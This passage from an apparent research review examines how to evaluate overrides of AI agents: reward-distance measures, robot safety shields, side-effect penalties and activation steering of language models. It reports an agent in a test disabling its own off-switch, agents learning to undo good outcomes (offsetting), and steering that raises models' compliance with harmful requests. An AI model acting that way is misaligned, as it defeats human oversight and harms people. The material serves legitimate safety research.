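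Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, to infer people's goals, observers need assumptions about rationality that they can't derive from behaviour. Engineers have more information about a machine because they usually know how they trained it. If they also log proposed and executed actions separately, they can see that the robot never chose the detour.

Overrides can provide evidence about the original objective. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent appears to share the user's preferences until A becomes unreachable, when it goes to C instead of B. An operator would expose this error by temporarily blocking A and letting the agent choose what to do next. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that observing an agent with one reward in sufficiently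 different environments can resolve the ambiguity about that reward, at least if the agent's choices have a known kind of randomness.

The evaluator still needs to see enough of the agent's own behaviour to identify its goal. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) tested four models that guess an agent's goal from part of its path. The best model's first guess was right 13.9% of the time after a tenth of the path, 36.3% after half and 58.5% after nine tenths. If a controller takes over near the start and keeps control, the agent's goal may be very hard to identify.

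### Measuring the distance between two objectives

If both controllers have a reward function, an evaluator can compare the functions directly. Subtracting one from the other is misleading, because potential-based shaping and a change of units can make the functions look very different without affecting which policy is best.

Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes both effects. It first converts each reward to a standard form in which any shaping cancels:

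C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

A small EPIC distance limits the regret from optimising the wrong reward. If π_A and π_B are the best policies for R_A and R_B, then

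J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 16K ‖R_A‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

‖R_A‖ is the overall size of the reward function, and K is larger if the chosen transitions cover the two policies' behaviour poorly. The limit is loose, because even with K = 1 and γ = 0.99 it is 1,600 times ‖R_A‖ times the distance. It also applies only to optimal policies, and an overridden agent's executed policy is seldom optimal for anything. The distance itself is harder to estimate when the data contain few of the possible transitions, a problem that *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses.

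*STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison; Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distances between reward functions, with stronger guarantees in a known environment. One version replaces each reward with the advantage A_π(s, a) of a fixed reference policy, which also appears in the performance difference lemma. This removes potential shaping and averages over the outcomes of each action. The evaluator then divides each set of advantages by its overall size, which removes the units, and measures the distance between the two results.

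The STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. If R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, the loss under R₁ from switching to π₂ obeys

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × STARC distance

where U is a constant for the environment. There is also a lower limit of the same form with a smaller constant, so a large distance guarantees that some such switch is costly. EPIC has no lower limit. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

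EPIC can still be the better choice if the environment may change. A penalty of 15 for breaking the vase and a penalty of 3 for going past it have a STARC distance of 0, because they rank all policies the same way in this building. EPIC gives them a positive distance, which is a useful warning if someone may glue the vase down, because the two penalties could then rank policies differently.

The junction example shows how STARC can compare two controllers. Suppose the operator's reward is R minus 20 for each broken vase. The robot's own route then returns 2, the detour 4, the diversion −4 and the wide swing −14. Under R, the robot's reward, the same routes return 6, 4, −4 and 6. If the reference policy picks one of the four at random, the advantages are the returns minus their average, which gives 5, 7, −1 and −11 for the operator and 3, 1, −7 and 3 for the robot. Dividing each list by its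 length as a vector (14 and 8.2) and halving the distance between the resulting vectors gives 0.72. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) also halves the distance, to keep the result between 0 and 1.

| Operator's penalty per broken vase | Operator's preferred run | STARC distance from R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Own route or wide swing | 0 |
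| 5 | Own route | 0.26 |
| 12 | Detour | 0.58 |
| 20 | Detour | 0.72 |

The detour lowers the robot's score by only 2, but the distance also reflects disagreements that haven't yet led to an override. With a penalty of 20, the operator would rather strand the robot than let it take the wide swing, and that switch would lower the robot's score under R by 10.

Someone who only sees the operator impose the detour can't calculate the exact distance, because any penalty above 10 explains the choice and the distance could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.87. They could calculate it if the operator stated the penalty.

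In larger environments, evaluators must estimate STARC distances from samples, which can inflate them badly. Skalse and colleagues compared five rewards for a simulated robot arm on the unhalved scale, which runs from 0 to 2. A shaped copy of the original reward came out at 0.90 instead of 0, and the exact opposite of the original at 1.71 instead of 2. The rewards were still in the right order, so sampled distances are more useful for ranking possible controllers than for deciding whether one of them shares the original objective.

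## What harm can an override do that the reward does not record?

The wide swing keeps the delivery robot's full return of 6 but raises the chance of a broken vase from 0.2 to 1, a harm that no calculation based on R can reveal.

The designers could count broken vases alongside the reward. This works for any harm that someone has thought of and can detect, such as collisions, near misses or speeding, but not for damage that nobody anticipated.

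### Counting known harms

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) counted how often a robot arm disturbed an object unrelated to its task, such as a glass near the dish it was reaching for. The original agent was a pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The overriding controller was a safety shield that modelled the object as one ellipsoid and the gripper, wrist and forearm as five more. Before each movement, the shield searched for the smallest change to the command that would keep the arm clear of the object, and it altered about a quarter of the commands.

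The simulated tests covered a stationary object and five patterns of motion, with 624 runs of each. The average results were:

| Outcome | Without shield | With shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collision | 65.62% | 27.27% |
| Task completed | 62.93% | 61.38% |
| Task completed without a collision | 29.35% | 50.43% |

The drop in task success was not statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that the shield left task success unchanged. Agarwal had decided in advance to call two rates equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference stayed within 3 percentage points of zero. The interval extended beyond that range, so the shield may have had no effect on task success or may have reduced it by more than 3 points.

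A separate benchmark used only stationary objects, with 1,600 runs of each system. The published rates for a version of the shield that kept its first estimate of the object's position allow a finer breakdown:

| Outcome | Without shield | With shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed, no collision | 15.1% | 52.9% |
| Completed, collision | 44.9% | 8.8% |
| Not completed, no collision | 1.5% | 21.9% |
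| Not completed, collision | 38.5% | 16.4% |

The total failure rate was 40.0% without the shield and 38.4% with it. The main change was that more of the failures happened without a collision. The third row alone could therefore give the false impression that the shield had ruined a fifth of the runs.

How much the shield reduced collisions depends on how a collision is defined. Agarwal counted a run as a collision if the object moved more than 1 mm from where it should have been, even if the arm never touched it. By that definition, the shield cut collisions on the moving-object benchmark by 58%. The cut was 76%, from 53.85% to 13.17%, if only runs with recorded contact are counted. In tests on a physical arm, the arm touched the object in 3 of 16 runs with the shield and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 runs with the shield and 13 without it, but 16 runs per condition are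 too few to show whether the shield reduced task success.

The shield can protect only the object it has identified, and in 6 of 624 runs in one test it protected the wrong one. The collision count also covers only the designated object, so it leaves out anything else the arm knocks over while avoiding that object.

### What the robot does after the filter fires

A filter that rejects an action must replace it. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* that the choice of replacement affected the outcome much more than the rule for rejecting actions did.

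In their simulation, a robot arm carries a metal object past a charged battery. The object can cause a short circuit if it comes close to both terminals at once, so the researchers recorded a hazard whenever it was within 20 mm of both. They tested three rules for intervening. The first rejected actions that would bring the object too close to both terminals, the second rejected actions that would bring it too close to either, and the third combined the two. With a suitable safety margin for each, all three cut the hazard rate from 26.9% to between 1.0% and 1.6%, with similar task success.

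They then fixed the rule and its margin and changed only the response. These are the results for the rule about both terminals, with 192 matched runs per row:

| Response to a rejected action | Task success | Hazard rate | Share of actions rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat from the terminals | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
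| Approximately smallest correction | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| First safe option on a list, closest to the command first | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

The robot's task success rate was 28 percentage points lower when it held still than when it retreated, and holding still did not make it any safer. The filter also rejected ten times as many actions, presumably because a robot that stays put keeps proposing the same blocked move.

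The two responses that stayed closest to the original command left far more hazard than retreating did, and their task success was higher, but not statistically significantly so. Cao and colleagues explain that a small correction lets the object keep moving along the edge of the forbidden region. That edge was at most 20 mm from the terminals, a distance that counted as hazardous, so there was no room for error. An evaluator who chose the filter with the least behavioural drift would therefore have picked a more dangerous one than the filter that retreats.

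Small corrections are sometimes a reasonable choice. Agarwal's shield also made the smallest change it could, and it prevented most contacts. An arm that skims past a glass does no harm, unlike an object hovering near both terminals, which already counts as a hazard.

The pattern partly held for a second robot policy, which had a hazard rate of 9.4% without a filter. Retreating lowered the rate to 3.1% under two of the rules and 6.2% under the third. The researchers tested the remaining responses only with the rule about either terminal, and none of them reduced the hazard rate.

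Near misses had to be counted because, in one set of runs, two thirds of the hazards occurred without the robot touching anything. A filter that waited for contact rejected 9.7% of actions without reducing the hazard rate, and it turned 17 successful runs into failures while rescuing only 2. But the distance that counts as a near miss can affect which filter looks safer. When the researchers rescored the same runs with a threshold of 50 mm instead of 20 mm, the ranking of two of their rules reversed. The simulation doesn't model electricity, so the 20 mm threshold uses distance as a stand-in for danger.

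### Harms that nobody listed

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a set of game-like environments that score an agent's reward and its side effects separately. The first agents trained there earned plenty of reward but caused large side effects. Designers of real systems seldom have a side-effect score, so they need a way to detect damage without listing everything that could be damaged.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed looking at what the agent can no longer bring about. After a vase breaks, for example, no sequence of actions leads back to a room with an intact vase. The reachability of state y from state x is

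R(x; y) = max_π E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y. The reachability is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there.

A simple measure would check only whether the agent can return to some baseline state s′. That measure reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so it can't distinguish one broken vase from a hundred. Relative reachability compares access to every state instead:

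d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose the delivery robot's building has 20 squares and one vase, which makes 40 states. If γ is 1 and the robot can reach every square, breaking the vase puts the 20 states with an intact vase out of reach, for a score of 0.5. With two vases, breaking one would score 0.5 and breaking both would score 0.75.

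Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced access to states with the ability to achieve other goals. Their method is called attainable utility preservation. The designer picks a set of auxiliary rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, which can be random. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the best expected return under Rᵢ after action a, and ∅ means doing nothing, then

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

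Suppose the auxiliary goals are putting flowers in the vase, worth 10, and parking by a window, worth 8. Both remain possible if the robot does nothing. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer achieve the first goal but can still achieve the second, so the penalty is 10/18, or about 0.56.

The absolute value counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off-switch can achieve more than one that lets people switch it off, and a measure of losses alone would not count this gain. In the researchers' off-switch test, a version that counted only losses disabled the switch.

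Both research teams designed their measures as penalties to subtract from an agent's reward during training. An evaluator can also use them to score a finished run, including one with an override.

### Later tests and objections

*Conservative Agency* tested its method on small grids with one possible side effect each. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved to SafeLife, where patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules and an agent can destroy them by accident. It used a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network derived from random exploration.

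On an easy building task, the new agent caused 28% as many side effects as an agent trained with PPO. The figure was 39% on a building task where new cells kept appearing at random, 63% on a more crowded one, and about three quarters on a task that involved removing cells. The new agent earned more reward than the PPO agent on the first two tasks, less on the crowded one and about the same on the removal task.

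Penalizing any change from the starting state is cruder than attainable utility preservation, but it prevented more side effects on the crowded and removal tasks, where little changed unless the agent acted. On the task where new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

Relative reachability is hard to use on this scale because its exact form requires computing the reachability between every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues considered impractical beyond small grids. Attainable utility preservation avoids that calculation, but Overman and Bayati (2026) point out in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that it still requires the best achievable return for each auxiliary reward. They also note that it offers no principled way to set the penalty's strength and no guarantee on how often harm occurs.

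Neither measure contains information about what people value. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats a thought experiment in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth and eventually shift the orbits of the planets. If impact meant the amount of matter displaced, this shift would count as a larger impact than killing everyone alive. An impact measure therefore needs some judgement about which changes matter. Random auxiliary goals avoid that judgement only if most of them happen to depend on the things people care about.

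A more immediate problem for overrides is that both measures track the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out for attainable utility preservation. Suppose the delivery robot's dead-end room is a single square that it can't leave. After the diversion, the robot can reach only 1 of the 40 states, so relative reachability gives a score of 0.975. That is nearly twice the score for breaking the vase, even though nothing is broken and the people in the building have lost only the use of a robot.

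An evaluator could instead ask which states the people can still bring about. They can carry the robot out of the room, but they can't restore a broken vase. This also closes a loophole that Naiff and Goel describe, in which an agent avoids a penalty on its own power by building a second machine whose abilities don't count as its own.

### Compared with what?

Every side-effect measure depends on a baseline. For an override, the evaluator can compare the run with a robot that does nothing or with the original agent left alone. For the vase, the added risk is

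added risk = P(vase breaks with the override) − P(vase breaks under the baseline)

| Run | Risk to the vase | Added risk against a robot that does nothing | Added risk against the original agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot's own route | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Detour | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Diversion | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Wide swing | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

To decide whether to allow the robot in, the building's owner needs to know how much risk the robot and its operator bring, which means comparing the robot with one that does nothing. The operator wants to know what the override changed, which requires comparing the overridden robot with the original agent.

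Agarwal's results depend just as much on the baseline. The shield lowered the collision rate by 38 percentage points compared with the unshielded arm, but the shielded arm's rate was still 27 points higher than that of a parked arm, which disturbs nothing.

Either baseline can hide harm. If the robot's own route always broke the vase, the wide swing would add no risk compared with the original agent, so a clumsier original agent makes overrides look safer. Comparison with a robot that does nothing fails when the original agent was about to help. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and an operator stops the robot on its way to catch it. The vase would also have broken with no robot there, so the added risk is 0 by that comparison, but 1 compared with the original agent.

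The choice of baseline can also make an override appear to cause harm that it didn't cause. If an operator makes the robot wait for one step and then lets it continue on its own route, the vase breaks with probability 0.2, the same as without the override. Comparing this with a robot that does nothing gives an added risk of 0.2, but that risk comes from the robot's own behaviour rather than the override.

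These baselines differ in purpose from the base used to calculate the retained share of the reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that research on side effects uses a baseline to measure impact, not to judge performance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, add that the default course of action need not be safe; it is used to filter out bad outcomes that the agent didn't cause.

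### When the comparison starts

"Doing nothing" is still ambiguous, because the evaluator has to decide when the inaction begins. The simplest alternative, which avoids that decision, is to compare the final state with the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues showed the flaw in this approach in their 2018 paper, using a simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which it can do without touching the dish. But once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can never be reached again. When relative reachability was measured from the starting state, the agent learned to take the dish off the belt.

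Agarwal avoided this mistake in the moving-object tests by measuring how far each object was from where its scripted motion should have taken it. Measuring from the object's starting position would have counted almost any movement as a collision.

Another option is to compare with a world in which the agent never acted. This removes the incentive to take the customer's sushi but causes a problem when the agent's task is to prevent something. In another of the 2018 tests, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the penalty counted an intact vase as a deviation for the rest of the run. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, which researchers call offsetting.

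*Conservative Agency* prevents offsetting by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the same stepwise baseline. This baseline can miss delayed harm. If the wide swing left the vase wobbling and the vase fell two steps later, no later step would be penalised, because doing nothing after the swing would not have saved it. The swing itself would be penalised only if the evaluator simulated what happened next.

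Even looking ahead isn't always enough. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent opens a door on its way to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Simulating the future penalises the agent for opening the door, but once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. The paper therefore recommends running the do-nothing comparison from the start of the episode, when the door was closed and the vase was safe.

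That recommendation brings back the risk of offsetting, although some offsetting is welcome, such as closing the door. Naiff and Goel suggest that undoing recent, temporary changes is often good, while undoing old ones can hurt people who have since made plans around them. The risk mainly concerns agents that learn from the score. An evaluator who only scores finished runs can start the comparison at the beginning without teaching an agent harmful offsetting, such as smashing vases, as long as nobody later trains the overriding controller on those scores.

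Sometimes no form of inaction is a sensible default. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car adds no harm compared with a crash. They suggest "following the road" as a better default, but say that such defaults are hard to define without reference to the task. When another controller overrides an agent, the agent's original policy can serve as the default, because it already determines what the car would do at each bend. It is a more useful baseline than inaction if it can keep the car on the road, but a poor one if it would have driven off the road anyway.

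## What changes when the override acts inside the network?

An operator who imposes the detour replaces an action that the delivery robot has already proposed. Activation steering intervenes earlier, while a neural network is still computing its output. Each layer of the network passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. To steer the network, someone adds another list of numbers, the steering vector v, at one of the layers:

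h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list of activations, h′ is the altered list, and α sets the strength. The network's weights stay the same. A common way to find v is to run the network on prompts that bring out a behaviour, such as concise answers, and on prompts that suppress it. The vector v is the average activations on the first set minus the average activations on the second.

The later layers receive h′ instead of h, so the network never produces the action it would have chosen from h. If a neural network drove the delivery robot and a steering vector made it take the detour, the logged override rate would be 0, as it was for the drones whose inputs a filter altered. An evaluator could find the true rate of 1/6 only by running the unsteered network on the same six observations.

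The comparison is harder for language models because each word or part of a word they write becomes part of the input for the next. Once the steered and unsteered answers differ by a word, the two models no longer have the same input. An evaluator can hold the text fixed and compare the two models' probabilities for the next word, for example with the KL divergence, but this doesn't show how a different word would have changed the rest of the answer. The evaluator can also have both models write complete answers and a judge score them. This measures the effect on the whole answer, but it takes many samples and the result depends on the judge.

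### A maze network with more than one goal

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching it. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, but in the tests it could be anywhere.

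Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split at a point they call the decision square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In others it went to the corner where the cheese used to be. Three distances, including the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The network therefore seemed to pursue different goals in different mazes, and its choice did not seem random.

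About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers, for a total of 32,768 numbers. The researchers found eleven channels that tracked the position of the cheese. When they set a single number in one of these channels to 5.5, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner.

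To measure how well they could redirect the network, they used the normalised path probability. For a target square t steps away, it is

P = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t)

where the actions are those along the direct route. Taking the t-th root makes short and long routes comparable: if every correct step has probability 0.9, P is 0.9 for a route of any length. Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from the mazes and targeted every open square in turn. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, P averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven.

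These figures are per-step probabilities, not success rates. If each of ten correct steps had probability 0.647, the network would follow the whole direct route 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% if each had probability 0.695. The network might still reach the target after a wrong turn, but P doesn't count those routes. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

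In another test, the researchers replaced the activations in the eleven channels with activations from a different maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, and in 11% of cases when it was in the same place. If the channels carried only the position of the cheese, the second figure should have been close to zero.

The effect looks much smaller when averaged over every open square. Action probabilities changed by an average of 1.26% when the other maze's cheese could be anywhere and 0.88% when it was in the same place. Replacing eleven randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. This average gives little weight to the choice that determines where the network ends up, because a maze has one decision square and many squares where the next step is obvious.

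### Preserved compared with what?

The maze network's original objective was already mixed, so an evaluator who wants to know whether an edit preserved it has to choose a reference. The training reward and the unedited network's behaviour are both reasonable choices, but they can give different results. Suppose an edit sends the network to the corner. It loses the full reward of 10 in a maze where the unedited network would have reached the cheese, but nothing in a maze where that network would have gone to the corner anyway. In the second maze, an edit that sends the network to the cheese gains 10 by the training reward but moves the behaviour away from the original policy.

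It is also unclear whether these edits change the goal at all. Mini and colleagues made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector while the network ran often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, but adding it did not make the network more likely to seek the cheese. The edit may therefore have removed information about where the cheese was without changing the network's tendency to go to it. The single-number edit could also leave that tendency intact, if it works by creating a false signal of cheese somewhere else. This distinction matters for measuring whether the goal survived, even if it doesn't matter to someone who cares only about where the network goes.

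### Side effects on 67 behaviours

A language model is trained to do many things, so steering it to be more concise, for example, could also make it less accurate or less careful. Researchers who study steering call these unintended changes side effects. Side effects are the closest thing available to a measure of how much steering harms the original objective, since the change in the steered behaviour is intended.

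Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behaviour affects others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made a steering vector for each of 67 behaviours. Between 47 and 52 of the vectors, depending on the model, reliably changed their target behaviour.

For each of those vectors, the researchers chose five strengths at which the model still wrote normal text. At each strength, the model answered each of 96 prompts four times. The prompts covered six kinds of situation, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests. A separate language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours.

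For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased. The effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is the average slope over the P prompts:

M(i, j) = (1/P) Σ slope(i, j, p)

The researchers call the full table of these averages a cross-effect matrix. Multiplying an entry by the width of the usable range of strengths gives the total change in score. That range varies so much between models that the researchers compare effects only within one model.

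Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, whereas vectors in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007. Some behaviours had many more side effects than others. In Gemma-3-4B, steering for initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering for detecting harmful intent affected 9. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variance in each matrix.

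Averaging can hide some effects. If a vector made answers warmer in emotional conversations and colder by the same amount in coding, the slopes would cancel and the matrix would show no effect on warmth. An evaluator who plans to use the model for only one of these purposes should therefore examine those prompts separately.

The effects also depend on which behaviour is steered. Steering Gemma-3-4B to be more thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with a significant effect in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases.

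### Forecasting side effects

Researchers often predict whether two behaviours will interfere by computing the cosine similarity of their steering vectors, which measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. This value is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so it can't predict both effects correctly when steering the first behaviour increases the second but steering the second decreases the first. In Ong and colleagues' data, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance, and the best of several variants explained 23%.

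Their own forecasts use only text from the unsteered model. They first fit a matrix W that predicts the activations a few layers later from the activations at the steered layer. For each behaviour j, they then fit a probe r(j), a set of weights that estimates the judge's score from those later activations. The forecast effect of vector v(i) is

forecast(i, j) = (W v(i)) · r(j)

In words, W carries the added vector forward through the network, and the probe estimates how much the result would look like behaviour j.

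The researchers tested this on steering vectors whose measured effects they had held back. They ranked the effects on the other behaviours from most negative to most positive and computed the correlation between the forecast and measured rankings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine similarity | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
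| Ong and colleagues' forecast | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Average effect of the other vectors on each behaviour | 0.262 | 0.191 | 0.150 |
| Agreement between repeated measurements | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The forecast beats cosine similarity in all three models but falls far below the last row, which shows the best result any method could be expected to achieve. The results also cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. Ong and colleagues describe side effects as "remarkably forecastable", which seems too strong for correlations below 0.4.

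The forecasts are more useful for predicting which way a behaviour will move. Among the top tenth of predicted effects, the predicted direction was right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. Ranking behaviours by how much they had changed under other vectors worked better for finding the largest effects regardless of direction. That simpler method needs a previously measured matrix, which took about 128,000 steered answers per model.

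These results all depend on the judge model's scores. A second judge model scored a sample of the answers very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but human raters reproduced the first judge's ordering on only four of the fifteen main behaviours checked.

### Comparing steering with a written instruction

Anyone who can steer a model can also tell it what to do. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared the two approaches as part of a test of 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it. The goal was to make the models include a given concept in their answers, even when it had little to do with the question. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept. The researchers tested most methods on 500 concepts but ran the more resource-intensive side-effect tests on only 50.

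They measured side effects in eleven ways, including fluency, relevance to the question, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. For each measure, they subtracted the steered model's score from the unsteered model's score on the same examples, reversing the sign where a lower score is better. They then divided by the measure's range and averaged:

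composite side effect = (1/11) Σ (deterioration in measure j / range of measure j)

A composite of 0.10 means that the measures deteriorated by an average of 10% of their ranges.

For the main prompting method, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the researchers put it before the question. On both models, no activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than this prompting method without also having a larger composite side effect. For example, A-PSR, which adapts the steering strength to each word, raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model, with a composite side effect of 0.11, and by 1.30 points on the larger one, with a composite side effect of 0.12.

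Despite this result, A-PSR might be the better choice for someone who needs the concept to appear as strongly as possible and can accept less relevant answers. In a separate test on the smaller model with English questions, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.31 points, compared with 0.96 for prompting. Relevance to the question fell by 0.48 points with A-PSR and 0.11 with prompting.

The ranking also depends on which measures go into the score. An older benchmark combines the concept score C, relevance I and fluency F in a harmonic mean:

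overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A-PSR does better than prompting under this formula, which leaves out knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety. It no longer has a clear lead when you count the other side effects too.

Yang and colleagues checked whether equal weighting of the eleven measures had produced their result. They drew a million random sets of weights and counted how often prompting was undominated, meaning that no other method had both a higher concept score and a smaller composite side effect:

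| How the weights were drawn | Gemma-2-2B-it | Gemma-2-9B-it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to equal | 100% | 100% |
| Every combination equally likely | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Mostly on a few measures | 88.61% | 92.07% |

The result is robust for people who care about many kinds of side effect, but less so for people who care about only one or two, because rankings by individual measures often disagreed. For example, the methods that caused the most refusals of harmless requests were often not the ones that did the most damage on other measures.

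An average like this can also hide one serious problem. If a method raised compliance with harmful requests by 55 percentage points and changed nothing else, its composite would be 0.05, less than half of A-PSR's. Improvements on some measures also offset deterioration on others, and some weak steering did improve scores on unrelated tests.

Side effects can also grow when the test language changes. Yang and colleagues repeated the test on the smaller model in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With most methods, the model still expressed the concept about as well as in English, but relevance fell further for 11 of the 13 methods and fluency fell further for 9.

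### Choosing a less disruptive change

Some researchers have tried to design steering that disturbs less of the original behaviour. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, start with a formula for the disturbance. If h is the original list of activations and x is the steered one, then

collateral damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The researchers estimate the matrix Σ from the model's activations on ordinary text. It gives more weight to directions in which those activations are usually large. Suppose the average squared activation is 9 in one direction and 1 in another, and the two are uncorrelated. The penalty for shifting the activations by 1 is then 9 in the first direction and 1 in the second.

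The COAST method fixes how closely x must line up with the steering vector and keeps the length of the activation vector unchanged. It then searches for the x that does the least damage under those constraints.

In Qwen2.5-14B, collateral damage correlated negatively with accuracy on six standard tests, with each correlation stronger than −0.9. This is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks, because the data points came from two methods at many strengths. Stronger steering raises the damage and tends to lower accuracy, so a much cruder measure of steering strength might have correlated almost as well.

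Nguyen and colleagues compared COAST with other methods on four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, steering them to comply with requests they would normally refuse. At equal success rates, the models' accuracy on the standard tests was up to 20% higher with COAST than with plain vector addition. But COAST was hardly better than Slerp, an older method that also preserves the length of the activation vector but gives changes in every direction equal weight. Averaged over all steering strengths, accuracy with COAST ranged from 0.25 percentage points below Slerp's to 0.33 above it, and the success rate ranged from 0.7 points below to 2.1 above.

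Much of the advantage over vector addition may therefore come from preserving the length, which both methods do. The averages could hide a larger benefit from Σ at particular strengths, since they include settings too weak or too strong to use.

### Replacing the part that receives the vector

Instead of choosing a different vector, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, changed the part of the network that receives it. They replaced one block of the model's computation with a substitute and trained the substitute while steering it. The training had three aims:

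- The steered model should show the target behaviour.
- On harmful requests, the steered model's next-word probabilities should stay close to those of the original, unsteered model.
- With steering off, the model should behave like the original.

The researchers then froze the substitute and fitted ordinary steering methods to the modified model. Their target behaviour was corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction and modification. They measured it as the average probability that a model gave to the corrigible answer on 716 two-choice questions. They measured the side effect as the share of 1,073 harmful requests that the model complied with. These requests came from three collections not used in training.

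These are the results for a steering vector fitted only to increase corrigibility:

| Model | Condition | Corrigibility | Harmful compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | Original, unsteered | 77.1% | 11.4% |
| | Original, steered | 79.7% | 42.5% |
| | Substitute, steered | 79.6% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original, unsteered | 76.7% | 17.2% |
| | Original, steered | 74.1% | 20.4% |
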